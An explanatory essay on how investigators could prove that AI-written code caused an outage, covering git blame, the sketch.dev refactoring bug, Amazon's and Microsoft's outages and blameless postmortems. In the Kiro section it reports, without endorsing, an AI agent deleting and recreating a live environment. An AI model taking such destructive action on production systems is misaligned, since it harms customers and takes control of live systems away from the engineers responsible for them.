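# Tracing software failures back to AI-generated code

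## What would it take to show that AI-written code caused an outage?

An outage is a period when a computer service stops working or works too badly to be useful. Many outages begin with a software change, and programmers now use AI models to write much of the code for such changes. AI-written code is code that a model produced, even if a person later reviewed or edited it. When a service containing such code fails, its customers, its managers and sometimes a regulator may want to know whether that code caused the failure. Engineers have long experience finding the code that failed but far less finding out who or what wrote it, which most repositories (where projects keep their code) don't record.

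*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports on a survey by Undo, a debugging company, of 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies in July and August 2026. About 81% said their organisation had had a production incident or outage linked to its use of AI coding tools in the previous six months. "Linked" is a loose word, and the leaders were giving their own judgement. The figure is good evidence of what they believe, but it doesn't measure how many of them could have proved the link.

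### How a change reaches production

Most teams manage their repositories with Git, a version-control system that keeps a history of every change. A programmer edits files on her own computer and then makes a commit, a recorded set of changes with an author, a date and a message. A colleague reviews the commit by reading its diff, a listing of the lines it removes and adds. If the colleague approves, someone merges the commit into the shared main version. Automated tests usually run along the way. Finally, the team deploys the merged code to production, the servers that customers use. Months may pass between the edit and the first harm. A latent defect is a fault that has no effect in running software until particular conditions trigger it.

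When something breaks, an engineer who has found the suspicious lines can run git blame, which prints each line of a file beside the commit that last changed it, with that commit's author and date. Git takes the author's name from the programmer's settings, so a commit full of AI-written code often carries only a person's name. The person or the tool can also name the AI in a commit trailer, a structured line at the end of the message such as "Co-authored-by", but Git does not require one. Git blame can also miss the bug-introducing commit, the one that put the defect into the code. If somebody later re-indents the line or moves it to another file, the command, run without extra options, shows that later commit instead.

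After a serious outage, engineers write a postmortem, a review of what happened, why, and what will change. Judging by Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026), Microsoft's report on its November 2026 Outlook outage has the usual parts: a detailed timeline, the defect and the conditions that exposed it, and a list of planned repairs. Many companies make their postmortems blameless, meaning that they examine the conditions behind people's actions and don't fault individuals.

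Many reviewers also avoid the term "root cause" and look for contributing factors, the conditions that together produced an incident. For example, engineers at eMudhra, an Indian company that issues the certificates browsers use to recognise genuine websites, wrote a script to move a secret key between devices from two manufacturers, and a bug in the script cut the key down to a single byte. Surfing Complexity's *Incidents in the news*, a running commentary on software failures, focuses less on the bug than on what led to it: hardware that arrived late, a deadline the engineers apparently believed they had to meet, and a security rule that kept them from creating the key at the site where they needed it. Each requirement was reasonable, but together they pushed the engineers into a workaround.

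### Four ways for AI to be involved

AI-written code is to blame for an outage only if a model wrote the faulty lines, but people who say that AI caused an outage may also mean one of three other things. A coding agent, an AI system that edits files, runs commands and submits changes in many steps with little human input, may have taken a harmful action, such as deleting a running system, without writing any faulty code. A person may have followed a model's wrong advice. Or AI may have found security flaws so fast that staff rushed out patches, one of which broke something.

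The best-known claim about a harmful action by an AI concerns Amazon's agent Kiro. According to Tech Brew's *a vibe check for ai coding* (2026), the Financial Times held Kiro responsible for an outage, but Amazon did not. The evidence for outages caused by wrong advice is thinner. In Undo's survey, 93% of the leaders said that an AI hallucination, a confident false statement by a model, had led to a wrong diagnosis of a problem's root cause. Because such advice comes after the problem has started, it can lengthen an outage and put the wrong cause into the postmortem, but the survey result does not show that bad advice caused an outage.

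Hurried patches became a public issue in November 2026, when a run of outages hit American companies and agencies within a week. The people who apply patches were under pressure, since Microsoft had fixed about 1,400 security flaws in one monthly update, compared with about 170 a year earlier, according to Entrepreneur's *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days*. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) pointed out that only one of the outages had an explicit public tie to AI. That outage struck an internal network of the National Security Agency (NSA), and Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said on television that the agency had been patching a vulnerability found with heavy help from AI. Business Standard's *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities* reports that the NSA described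 the problem as "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance", and that Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said she suspected the patches. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner told Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, that botched patches had caused the banks' outages too. JPMorgan Chase had publicly mentioned only a software bug, and Microsoft had called its own outage "not related to cyber or AI".

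Even if Warner's office is right, this account doesn't show that AI wrote the faulty code. A person may have written every line of a patch for a flaw that a model found. The four kinds can also occur together, since one tool may find a flaw, overstate its urgency and draft the repair. Forlini asked several of the questions that would distinguish them but had no answers to report. Her questions included whether the AI had exaggerated the flaws and whether it had recommended changes in bulk that a person then approved with little scrutiny.

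Ordinary automation belongs to none of the four. Hall (2026), in *AI code quality*, gives the example of Amazon's DynamoDB database, which failed in October 2025 because two automated steps interfered with each other's timing. Amazon publicly attributed the failure to a defect in automation. Hall warns that people who blame a language model for every outage will miss the mechanism that made the outage possible.

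### The chain of proof

To show that AI-written code caused an outage, an investigator has to establish four things:

1. These lines were faulty.
2. The fault produced the outage.
3. An AI wrote the lines.
4. A person working without AI would probably not have made the same mistake.

The fault is usually the easiest to prove. The investigator needs the faulty lines, a statement of what they should have done, and a test that fails with them and passes once they are corrected. This is harder when nobody wrote down the intended behaviour, or when the tests came from the same source as the code. In the conference talk *From Vibes to Outages*, Kalache (2025) warned of AI-generated tests that mirror flawed logic. Such tests pass because they repeat the code's mistake, so the investigator has to establish the intended behaviour from an independent source.

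To connect the fault with the outage, engineers compare the time of deployment with the first errors, read the logs, and trace the path from the defect to the failure. The strongest evidence comes from putting the fault into a copy of the system, seeing the copy fail in the same way, then removing the fault and seeing the copy recover. Tracing can be very exact, as it was after AT&T's long-distance telephone network collapsed in 1990. *All Circuits are Busy Now* reports that technicians had upgraded the software of 114 switches in early December, and that despite rigorous testing, the code that handled recovery contained one faulty line. When a switch recovered from a fault and began to route its backlog of calls, its closely timed messages shut down other switches, which did the same when they recovered. The network blocked more than 50 million calls in nine hours. The investigators could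 identify the faulty line, a misplaced "break", and follow its effect from switch to switch.

Proving that a fault caused an outage requires showing that the outage would not have happened without it. The fault need not be the only cause, since the same may be true of several contributing factors. A misdiagnosis of the kind Undo's respondents reported would invalidate the proof at this step, before anyone had asked whether AI wrote the faulty code.

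Proving that AI wrote the code takes different evidence from proving that the code was at fault. A saved session between the programmer and the model would be enough, as would a provenance record, which is stored data on who or what produced particular commits or lines. A trailer in the commit message or the programmer's own testimony also helps. The tests and logs that prove the fault can't establish authorship, because code runs the same way regardless of who or what wrote it.

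The last claim, that the outage probably would not have happened without the AI tool, cannot be tested directly because nobody can rerun the same programmer's work without the tool. An investigator can only compare how often people and models make such a mistake in such a task. The result is a probability of causation, the chance that a failure involving AI-written code would not have happened if a person had written the code without AI. "Probably" means that this chance is above one half. Whether statistics can supply the figure is a separate question.

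The kind of mistake matters too. In *What Is Code Review For?*, Glyph argues that people's errors vary with their experience, while a model's are spread more evenly. He says that even a very capable model makes extremely common mistakes, because they are common in the text it learned from. If he is right, people also make many of the mistakes found in AI-written code, and for those it will be hard to show that a person would have avoided them. The answer also depends on who would otherwise have written the code. A beginner's mistake is much stronger evidence against the model if it replaced a senior engineer than if it replaced a beginner.

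An investigator can often establish what the fault was and what it did, because the code still exists and can be run again. There may be no record, though, of whether an AI wrote the code. Better record-keeping would fix that, but even a complete record would not include the code a person would have written instead.

Showing that AI-written code caused an outage does not settle who is responsible for it. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter, holds that when a tool causes an outage, the engineer who let it run unchecked is at fault. That may well be the right rule for a workplace, and it is compatible with every claim in the chain, since an engineer can be fully responsible for an outage that would not have happened if she had written the code herself.

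### When several hands wrote the code

The claim that an AI wrote the lines assumes that the lines have one author. An invented case shows how quickly that assumption fails.

Ruth, a programmer at an online shop, asks a model for code that retries a card payment when the bank doesn't respond. The model drafts a loop that gives up after three attempts. Ruth changes it to read the number of attempts from a settings file and, for her own tests, adds a rule that zero means no limit. Some weeks later, she asks a second model to refactor the file (reorganize the code without changing what it does). The second model simplifies how the program reads its settings, so a missing number now counts as zero. Her colleague Omar approves the change. In the spring, an engineer sets up a new server and forgets the settings file. The server retries every failed payment endlessly, and the payment system crashes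 under the load.

Ruth wrote the rule that zero means no limit, and a model wrote the line that turns a missing number into zero. Neither does any harm alone, and the outage required both. Git blame shows Ruth's name on both because she committed both. An investigator could use the saved sessions to prove that the second line is AI-written, but that line is only half of the fault. Ruth might have avoided the mistake if she had refactored by hand, since the rule about zero was her own, but she might have forgotten it by then. The second line is still AI-written even though Omar approved it. The leaders in Undo's survey reported that 35% of AI-generated code reaches production before their teams have fully understood it.

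The same difficulty arose in a dispute over rsync, a program from the 1990s that many backup systems depend on. After an update broke some backups, users searched the project's history and found dozens of commits under the names "tridge and claude", according to the press report *'Please do not vibe f–- up this software'*. Tridge is Andrew Tridgell, rsync's creator, and Claude is Anthropic's AI model. One commenter, GodelNumbering, picked out a commit that made the program fill all newly allocated memory with zeros, which slows the program when the blocks are large. A later commit undid the change. The commenter took the change to be Claude's work and a good example of what a language model misses.

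Tridgell says the change was his idea and he wrote it. He had asked Claude to tidy a series of commits, and the tool added its name to everything it modified. If so, the trailer correctly marked the change as AI-assisted, meaning that an AI tool took some part in it, and the reader who inferred that AI wrote the code was wrong. Nothing ties this commit to the broken backups, either. AI did play an indirect part. OSnews reports that Tridgell was strengthening rsync's defences in response to a flood of AI-generated security reports, which fits the pattern of the hurried patch.

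### The sketch.dev outages of July 2025

The company behind sketch.dev, which makes a coding agent, had a series of outages in July 2025 and itself attributed them to code that a language model had written. Schneier (2025), in *LLM Coding Integrity Breach*, summarised the bug for readers of his security blog. The model was refactoring, and as it moved a block of code from one file to another it changed the word "break" to "continue". In many programming languages "break" leaves a loop and "continue" goes back to the top for another round. A made-up loop shows what the difference does:

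```
repeat:
    fetch the next item
    if the fetch failed:
        log the error
        break        (after the move: continue)
    process the item
```

When a fetch fails, "break" ends the loop after one line in the log, while "continue" makes the program try again immediately. If the fetch keeps failing, the program retries and logs the failure endlessly. At sketch.dev, this endless loop crashed the system.

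A person had reviewed the change. One of Schneier's readers was surprised that the team had relied on manual review when automated tests of the old and new code could have caught the slip. The diff format helps explain why the reviewer missed it. Git normally shows a moved block as deleted lines in one file and added lines in another, so a reviewer has to compare the two by eye to find one altered word. Another reader, David Leppik, guessed that a model's refactoring of 500 lines would contain one or two bugs, and suggested that a reviewer would struggle to find them. He was also skeptical of relying on tests, since the AI had probably written those too and programmers often skip tests for error handling.

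The evidence in this case is strong for the first links in the chain. The fault is a single word, and anyone who knows the programming language can see what it does. The path from that word to the crash is short and mechanical, though it also required a contributing factor, the original error that sent the program into the loop. The evidence that AI wrote the word is the company's own statement. This is testimony, but it comes from people who were there, and the company sells a coding agent, so it had a strong commercial reason to blame something else.

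An opponent would most likely challenge the comparison with human programmers, but the sketch.dev case provides more evidence on this point than most. A programmer who moves a block of code normally cuts and pastes it, which leaves every character unchanged, whereas a language model writes the block out again and can get a word wrong. According to Leppik, the company responded by letting the model copy and paste too, which makes sense only if the rewriting was the problem. People also make mistakes with "break", as AT&T's programmers did in 1990, but they made that mistake while writing new code, not copying old code.

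The tool's speed complicates the question. Leppik observed that a model can do in under a minute a refactoring that would take a person a week. Without the model, the team might have left the code where it was, in which case the outage would not have happened, for a reason unrelated to how carefully models write. If a person had done the same refactoring by hand, "break" would probably have survived the move. This is an inference from how programmers move code, not from data on how often they make mistakes when they do.

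## What happened when outages at Amazon and Microsoft were blamed on AI?

Amazon and Microsoft denied that AI had caused their outages, whereas the company behind sketch.dev volunteered that a model had written its faulty code. Outsiders can't read Amazon's or Microsoft's code to check. Both companies sell AI coding tools, so they had a commercial reason to deny it, but they also knew far more about the failures than their accusers did. The evidence against Amazon comes from unnamed insiders and internal documents that reached the press, while the case against Microsoft was mostly suspicion.

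### Kiro and the Cost Explorer interruption

Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, has a service called Cost Explorer that shows customers what they spend on AWS. In December 2025, Cost Explorer failed in one region. The Financial Times, citing four unnamed sources, reported that Amazon's AI agent Kiro had chosen to delete and recreate an environment, the running software and settings that a service depends on. The newspaper said the interruption lasted 13 hours.

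Amazon replied the next day that the cause was "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls", and not AI. The problem was in a role, a set of AWS permissions that a person or program can take on. Amazon stressed that the event affected only one service in one of 39 regions and that no customer had contacted the company about it. It called the interruption "brief" but did not give its length.

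These two accounts could both be largely true. An engineer could have set up the role wrongly, and Kiro could then have used it to delete the environment. Amazon did not mention Kiro in its reply or say who or what had deleted anything. It did call another of the newspaper's claims, that a second event had affected AWS, "entirely false". Amazon could have denied Kiro's part just as bluntly, and the fact that it didn't is modest evidence that the four sources were right about the deletion. It is only modest because companies leave things out of statements for many reasons.

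The Financial Times described a harmful action, not AI-written code, so the chain of proof changes slightly. An investigator would have to show that deleting the environment was a mistake, that the deletion caused the interruption, that Kiro chose to do it, and that an engineer working without Kiro would probably not have done the same. Amazon's reply mainly concerns the last point. The company argued that the problem "could occur with any developer tool (AI powered or not)" or with manual work.

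This is a good argument as far as prevention goes. Permissions exist to limit the damage anyone can do, by accident or on purpose. If Amazon had banned Kiro but left the role alone, an engineer's mistaken command or a short script with no AI in it could still have used that role to delete the environment and cause the same interruption. Deleting and recreating an environment is also a normal repair in many cloud systems, where engineers keep a written description of the environment and rebuild from it. It does harm when customers are using the environment at the time.

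Amazon's reply is weaker as an argument about what caused this particular interruption, because it shows only that the same thing was possible without AI. Suppose 100 engineers had been given the same role and task, with no agent, and ten of them would have deleted the environment. Amazon would be right that the error can happen by hand, but the probability of causation would still be 90%, since in 90 cases out of 100 the interruption would not have happened without the agent. If 80 of the engineers would have deleted the environment, the probability would be 20%. Amazon offered no evidence about what its engineers usually do in that position. Its reply supports the claim that the role was a contributing factor, but gives no reason to doubt that Kiro's choice was one too.

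Amazon also said it had added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access, which means a second person must approve anyone's access to live systems. The rule would guard against mistakes by engineers as well as by AI agents, so it is not evidence of which worried Amazon more.

### The outages on Amazon's shopping site

In March 2026 Amazon's retail website and app had several outages within about a week. The company's Stores division discusses such failures at a weekly operations meeting. An internal briefing note linked the outages to "Gen-AI assisted changes", and someone reportedly deleted the reference before the meeting.

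Whoever made the deletion may have wanted to spare the company embarrassment, or may simply have been correcting the draft. People who prepare briefings often write down a suspected cause and remove it when the facts don't support it. Telling which happened here would require knowing who made the edit and what they had learned since the first draft.

Even the unedited note would not show that a model had written faulty code. Readers who took "Gen-AI assisted changes" to mean AI-written code assumed too much, because "assisted" could also describe changes made by an engineer who asked a chatbot for advice and then did all the work herself.

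Business Insider reported on a more specific document, an internal review that identified Amazon Q, the company's AI assistant, as a primary contributor to an outage on 2 March that led to about 120,000 lost orders. A larger outage followed on 5 March, but the finding about Amazon Q does not apply to it, so the finding is not evidence that AI contributed to the larger outage.

Amazon answered that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools and that "none involved AI-written code". In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon did not date the incident or name the tool. If it meant the outage of 2 March, Amazon and its internal reviewers agree on the main facts and differ only on how much they blame the advice. The reviewers reportedly called Amazon Q a primary contributor, but Amazon said publicly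 that "the cause was unrelated to AI".

This last claim is hard to reconcile with Amazon's own description of events, in which a tool gave bad advice and an engineer followed it. Amazon says its systems let the engineer's error spread further than it should have, and it treats this weakness as the cause. Many reviewers would agree that the weakness deserved most of the attention. People at a company of Amazon's size make mistakes all day, and most of those mistakes do no harm because something stops them, so a reviewer who wants to prevent the next outage will ask why nothing stopped this one. But even if the weakness is the factor most worth repairing, the bad advice was still part of the sequence of events that led to the outage.

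This case is closer than Kiro's to what could have happened to a person working alone. An engineer without the tool might have opened the same outdated page and made the same mistake, in which case the fault would lie mainly with whoever let the page go out of date. But she might also have noticed an old date at the top or a reference to a system that no longer existed. A tool that turns the page into a short answer can hide those signs. Amazon said the tool "inferred" its advice, which suggests that the page may not have stated it explicitly. An investigator would want to compare the page with the tool's answer.

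Amazon has clearly denied that AI wrote the code behind the outages it was discussing. It described them as separate failures over the course of a week, all in its retail systems, so the denial doesn't cover outages in earlier months or at AWS.

Amazon also said that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial assertions, while other outlets kept repeating the false claims. The wording implies that the corrections involved AI-written code, but Amazon did not say which assertions the newspaper had changed. Its statement therefore does not show that the Financial Times withdrew the whole story. Some reports had also claimed that Amazon introduced new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools, which would have been indirect evidence that the company itself saw the tools as a problem. Amazon called these reports false and said it had updated its internal guidance.

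### The Microsoft 365 outage

Microsoft 365 is a subscription that includes Outlook email, Teams chat and the Office programs. Its email runs on a service called Exchange Online. Users connect to it through a gateway, a group of servers that pass their requests on. On 12 November 2026, most of the gateway's servers in North America stopped responding, and many people around the world lost access to their email for nearly 24 hours.

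According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), released on 20 November, the servers had a latent defect from a change that Microsoft had begun rolling out in July. Business Standard's *Over 80% of servers were down at peak of global outage* reports that Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive who explained the outage in public, described the change as a fix made specifically for these gateway servers. Standard versions of Windows did not have the defect.

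The fault was a form of lock contention. Programs use locks to stop two tasks from changing the same data at once, and a task must wait if another holds the lock it needs. A server with more processor cores runs more tasks at once, so more of them compete for the same lock, and a delay that is trivial on a small machine can halt a large one. Microsoft had tested the fix under load, but on weaker machines with fewer cores. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the contention was worse on the newer machines, which had more cores.

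The times in the table come from three accounts of Microsoft's final report: IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*, El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* and 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2026 | Microsoft starts to roll out the fix. It runs for more than three months without visible trouble. |
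| 12 November, 01:07 | A routing problem in the eastern United States makes Teams connections time out. Teams traffic moves automatically to a gateway that also serves Exchange Online. |
| 12 November, 16:20 | The main incident begins during peak North American traffic, with nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity out of service. |
| 12 November, 19:20 | By this time, engineers have worked out that the problem is the number of unavailable servers and not a surge in traffic. |
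| 13 November, 07:20 | Engineers reverse the July change on part of the capacity. |
| 13 November, 16:10 | The impact on customers ends. |
| 14 November, 04:15 | Microsoft declares the incident resolved. |

When a gateway server fails, Microsoft's systems send its users to the servers that still work, which normally keeps the service running. In November this spread the failure, because each server that stopped left more work for the rest and made them more likely to hit the same defect. At the worst point, more than 80% of the North American servers were unresponsive. When North America had no capacity left, traffic moved to other regions and the problem spread there too.

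### Several conditions at once

Microsoft's strongest argument against a simple explanation of the outage is that several things had to happen at once. In its final report, Microsoft listed the defect, the reduced capacity, the extra Teams traffic and the North American peak.

Ten servers share 800 requests a second at the daily peak, or 80 each. Each could handle 200, but a defect makes any server stall if it receives more than 95. Teams then adds 90 requests a second while one server is out for maintenance, so the remaining nine receive about 99 each. One stalls, the load on the other eight rises to about 111 each, and soon they have all stalled. The load per server would have stayed below 95 with all ten servers working (89), without the Teams traffic (about 89), or at a quieter time of day with 600 requests a second instead of 800 (about 77). Without the defect, the nine servers could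 have handled 99 each.

In this example the outage needs all four conditions, so each of them, including the defect, is a cause. Microsoft said much the same about the defect in the real case. It wrote that the three operating conditions together were within the normal range and "would not have caused a disruption without the underlying defect". Given that account, it is still fair to ask who or what wrote the July fix.

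Microsoft can still argue that who wrote the fix would explain only a small part of the outage. Better test machines might have caught the defect. Barriers between regions should have kept the failure in North America, but a separate problem stopped them from working. Information Age's *Microsoft issues 'Code Red' after huge global outage* quotes the final report as concluding that Microsoft's "regional failure zones are too large". In an internal memo that Reuters reviewed, the Microsoft vice-president Amanda Silver relayed a remark by Lamanna that the component had already gone through about ten years of "acceptable failures". If it turned out that a model had written the July fix, the headline "AI caused the outage" would identify one contributing cause but leave out the test machines and the oversized failure zones.

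Microsoft has good evidence that the defect caused the outage. When engineers first brought servers back, the waiting traffic overwhelmed them and they stopped responding again. Engineers then wrote an update that returned the code to its earlier state. They took servers out of service in groups, restarted them, applied the update, restarted them again and put them back, and the service recovered. This is close to a test of whether removing the fault fixes the system, but the engineers were also controlling how fast traffic returned, which could have contributed to the recovery.

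Engineers tend to suspect whatever changed last, but the faulty change was more than three months old, so its timing was little help to investigators. Its age also slowed the repair. Lamanna wrote that Microsoft's normal tools for undoing a change couldn't quickly reverse one made that long ago.

### What Microsoft said about AI

Microsoft denied a link with AI on Friday 13 November, while it was still restoring the service. Reguerra, in *Microsoft confirms global outage resolved, rules out cyberattack*, quotes the company as calling the outage "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI/agents". Later articles paraphrase the denial in different ways. El Cronista says that the final report ruled out "the use of AI tools". IBTimes UK says Microsoft denied that "AI tooling" caused the incident, and Business Today's *Microsoft sets 1 hour recovery goal after historic outage* says it denied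 that "AI agents" did. The differences in wording may come from the journalists rather than Microsoft.

The differences in wording affect whether Microsoft denied that a model wrote the July fix. If it meant only that no agent set off the events of 12 November, by moving the Teams traffic or taking servers out of service, for example, a model could still have written the fix. A denial that AI tools had any part in the causes would cover the fix too. "AI/agents" can be read either way. "AI tooling" is broader than "AI agents" and could include a coding assistant, but it does not clearly refer to one that an engineer used in July.

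The circumstances somewhat favour the broader meaning. Nickelsburg, in *As Microsoft services return online, company says outage wasn't caused by AI*, understood Friday's statement as a response to online rumours that Microsoft had laid off experienced staff and was relying more on AI. A denial limited to agents acting that week would have addressed only a small part of those rumours.

But Microsoft's account of the outage was still changing. On Friday the company blamed an earlier "network capacity upgrade" whose effects had surfaced after a recent network change. Two days later, the preliminary report traced the defect to the July fix, which may be the same cause in different words. The explanation for the missing 14% of capacity also changed between the preliminary and final reports. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* says that Microsoft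 at first attributed it to an unrelated issue from the day before. The final report attributed it to planned maintenance. Such revisions are normal while engineers are still investigating, but they are a reason not to rely heavily on a few words from the first day.

In her memo, Silver called the response inside the company a "fog of war". Engineers had exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 Teams chats, and the diagnostic data was so scattered that they struggled to keep a shared record of their theories and decisions. They had probably identified the July change by the time Microsoft issued the denial, since they began reversing it at 07:20 UTC that Friday. Finding out whether an AI tool had helped write the change was a separate task that would not help restore email.

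Microsoft has not clearly said whether AI wrote the faulty July fix. In Business Standard's account, Lamanna explained what the fix was for and why testing had missed the defect, but not who or what had written the fix. USBE Online's *Digital Fragility in the Age of AI* reports that someone replying to him on X asked whether AI had introduced the bug in July. A yes or no to that question would have told the public more than "not related to AI/agents".

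Microsoft's failure to answer is not evidence that AI wrote its July fix, as some suspected. The Financial Times had four sources for its story about Kiro, and Business Insider had an internal review of the 2 March outage. Coverage of the Microsoft outage offered no comparable support for the suspicion, and the accounts of Silver's memo do not suggest that a model wrote the fix. People have been writing code with lock contention for decades. Even if Microsoft's records showed that AI wrote this code, an investigator would still have to show that an engineer without AI would probably have avoided a fault that Microsoft's own load tests missed.

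### Could an outsider check the denials?

Outsiders can check that a service failed, roughly when, and for how long, because customers notice, but they can't inspect the code. Users of rsync could search the project's public history for Claude's name, but Amazon's retail systems and Microsoft's gateway servers have no such history. Microsoft gave its customers a 15-page final report, much more than Amazon published about either of its cases, but that too is the company's own account.

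In the Kiro case, an investigator would want the log that records who or what ordered the deletion. But if Kiro was working through an engineer's role, the entry might show only that role, much as git blame can show a programmer's name beside lines that a model wrote. The saved session between the engineer and Kiro would be better evidence, since it could show whether the engineer asked for the deletion or the agent came up with it. Amazon examines such incidents through an internal process called Correction of Error, so its staff may well have looked at these records, but they have not published them.

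A reviewer should be able to check Amazon's account of the outdated wiki page in its statement about the March outages within a few minutes, by comparing the page with the tool's answer, since both probably still exist. Amazon's other claim, that no incident involved AI-written code, is harder to verify because the reviewer would have to establish how people wrote every relevant line in each change behind the outages. Unless Amazon records this as its engineers work, its own staff would have to rely on their colleagues' memories, and Amazon may be unable to prove the claim even if it is true.

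The question about Microsoft's July fix is narrower because it concerns a single change whose date is known. Someone at Microsoft can look up the commit and ask the person named on it whether an AI tool helped. That person should still remember after four months, and the tool may have kept a record of the session. Outsiders have to wait for Microsoft to report the answer.

Until somebody opens these records, readers have to judge the statements by who made them and how specific they are. An admission that hurts the speaker deserves more trust than a denial that helps, so the most believable part of Amazon's March statement is that an engineer followed bad advice from an AI tool. A specific denial also deserves more trust than a vague one, because it is riskier to make if it is false. Amazon's employees were already talking to reporters, and any of them who knew of AI-written code behind a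 March outage could have contradicted the company with a single document. Microsoft's denial, "not related to cyber or AI/agents", was less risky because if a record later showed that a model had written the July fix, the company could reply that it had meant only agents.

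## Do blameless postmortems leave AI's part out?

Outsiders usually have to rely on a company's own account of an outage, and the fullest is normally its postmortem. Companies keep postmortems blameless so that engineers can speak freely about what they did, but a review that avoids blaming anyone might also leave out an AI tool somebody used, even if nobody meant to hide it.

### Why engineers defend blameless review

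Blameless review began in health care and avionics, where mistakes can kill people, according to *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of Google's book on keeping large services running. John Allspaw argued for it in software in 2012, while at Etsy, an online marketplace. In a comment on The Friday Deploy's *Is your "blameless" culture really blameless?*, he says he coined the term "blameless postmortem".

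In *Learning from Failure at Etsy*, the version of his essay on his blog Kitchen Soap, Allspaw's argument is mainly about information. An engineer whose action contributed to an accident knows things nobody else does, such as what she assumed and what she expected to happen. If she fears punishment, she will leave out details. Managers then lose sight of how people really work, hidden faults remain, and another accident becomes more likely. A blameless review lets her give a full account without that fear. Allspaw denies that this frees her of responsibility, because he expects her to help prevent the next failure.

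Google tells its reviewers to assume that everyone had good intentions and acted sensibly on the information they had. Its chapter on postmortems describes an engineer who released a change that took down a critical service for four minutes. He reversed it immediately, and thousands of colleagues, including the company's founders, later applauded him at a staff meeting. Not every company convinces its staff that they won't be blamed. ACM Queue describes a typical review meeting where somebody may remind the participants that they are all blameless, but they may not believe it.

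Allspaw drew on Sidney Dekker, who studies human error in accidents. Dekker's *The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations* (2017), a reissue of an older book, criticises what he calls the bad apple theory, the belief that systems are safe apart from a few unreliable people. In one of his cases, a private jet pitched so violently that seven passengers died. Prosecutors charged the pilots, who had ignored a warning light. But the light had been on for four months, and the pilots had no instructions for it in any manual or checklist. Dekker wants investigators to find out why an action made sense to people at the time. Here, part of the explanation is the equipment, because the pilots had learned to ignore a light that stayed on for months.

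### Root causes and contributing factors

Some of the same writers reject the idea of a root cause. In *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998), Cook, a physician, calls it "fundamentally wrong" to attribute an accident to a root cause. Hospitals, power stations and similar systems have many layers of defence, so a disaster takes several small failures together, each necessary but none sufficient on its own. Cook thinks people single out one failure because of a social need to blame something specific. In *The Complexity of Failure* (2011), Dekker, Cilliers and Hofmeyr also question whether an investigation can produce the one "true story" of an accident.

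Many engineers still use the term "root cause". Google expects a postmortem to record "the root cause(s)", and the first question in *Incident Review*, the software company GitLab's published guidance for its own staff, is whether the review has clearly identified the root cause. GitLab's reviewers need to know the type of cause to choose the repair, since a faulty code change needs different repairs from a server that ran out of capacity. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Google's plural allows for several causes.

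The choice between "root cause" and "contributing factors" can still affect what reviewers record about AI. A reviewer who must name a single root cause has to choose between, say, the faulty line and the missing test, and is unlikely to record how the line was written. A list of contributing factors can include all three. A reviewer who accepts Cook's argument can still find that AI-written code was one of the necessary conditions.

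Cook also gives a reason to look for that condition deliberately. He argues that new technology often removes small, frequent failures but makes rare, large ones possible. Because the large failures are rare, a company may change many other things before one happens, which makes the technology's contribution hard to see.

### How AI can drop out of the review

When a code change causes an incident, GitLab tells its reviewers to ask "what let the defect escape?" They look at the tests, the code review, whether the team released the change in stages, and how quickly the team could undo it. These questions apply whether a person or a model wrote the defect, and GitLab's published guidance includes no question about which one did.

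Public reports also often leave out who or what wrote the faulty code. In June 2025, a policy entry with blank fields crashed a component of Google Cloud around the world. In the report, which Willison quotes on his blog, Google said the code lacked proper error handling and a feature flag, a switch that lets engineers turn new code off. The quoted passage doesn't identify who or what wrote the code. That omission is mostly reasonable when the goal is to prevent a repeat, because both safeguards would have helped regardless of the code's author.

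Authorship matters more when the way a tool works explains the fault. For example, the sketch.dev team's reported fix was to let its model copy and paste code. To find that fix, the team had to know that a model had moved the code. A review that covered only how the changed word got past a reviewer would probably have recommended better tests or closer reading, which are useful but would have left the model retyping every block it moved.

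Engineers may also keep quiet about AI to protect themselves. Git shows the engineer's name on the commit, so if she reports that a model drafted the faulty lines, her colleagues may conclude that she neither wrote them nor read them properly. *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,026 engineers judged the same Python code. Those who believed that its author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower on average, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. Atlassian, a workplace software company, ran a similar experiment with nearly 1,000 American office workers. Participants were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend a colleague for a prominent project if the colleague had disclosed using AI, although the work was identical.

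Neither experiment involved an outage or a postmortem. Atlassian also found that about three in four workers are open about their AI use with managers and colleagues, so the penalty doesn't keep most people from disclosing it in ordinary circumstances. The stakes are higher after an outage, and colleagues may think less of someone even if a blameless review rules out formal punishment.

Companies that let AI write their postmortems may also leave out AI's part in a failure. Hochstein, in *I am dreading our LLM-written incident report future*, accepts that language models can help gather data, but points out that they won't talk to the people involved. An engineer's memory may be the only evidence that she used a model to write the code, and a report that AI compiles from logs would miss it.

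### Naming a tool without blaming a person

None of this follows from the principle of blamelessness. Its purpose is to get people who fear for their jobs to talk about what happened. That reason doesn't apply to an AI tool, because criticising the tool in a review doesn't make its saved sessions less complete.

Reviewers already name other tools freely. The internet company Cloudflare's report on its large outage in November 2025 included the failed program's error message, down to the function call in the Rust programming language. Anthropic published a report the same year describing a bug specific to one type of Google chip. Willison quotes both reports, and neither company was accusing its engineers by naming the language or the chip.

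Investigators in a blameless review are also supposed to examine tools. Dekker tells them to work out how tools and tasks influenced people's decisions. *Behind Human Error*, a report by Woods, Johannesen and colleagues that Allspaw quotes, counts poor interaction between people and computers among the latent failures that can contribute to an accident. In his essay on Kitchen Soap, Allspaw wants engineers to describe their assumptions. If an engineer approved a change because she assumed that the model had only moved some code, she has to mention the model to explain her decision.

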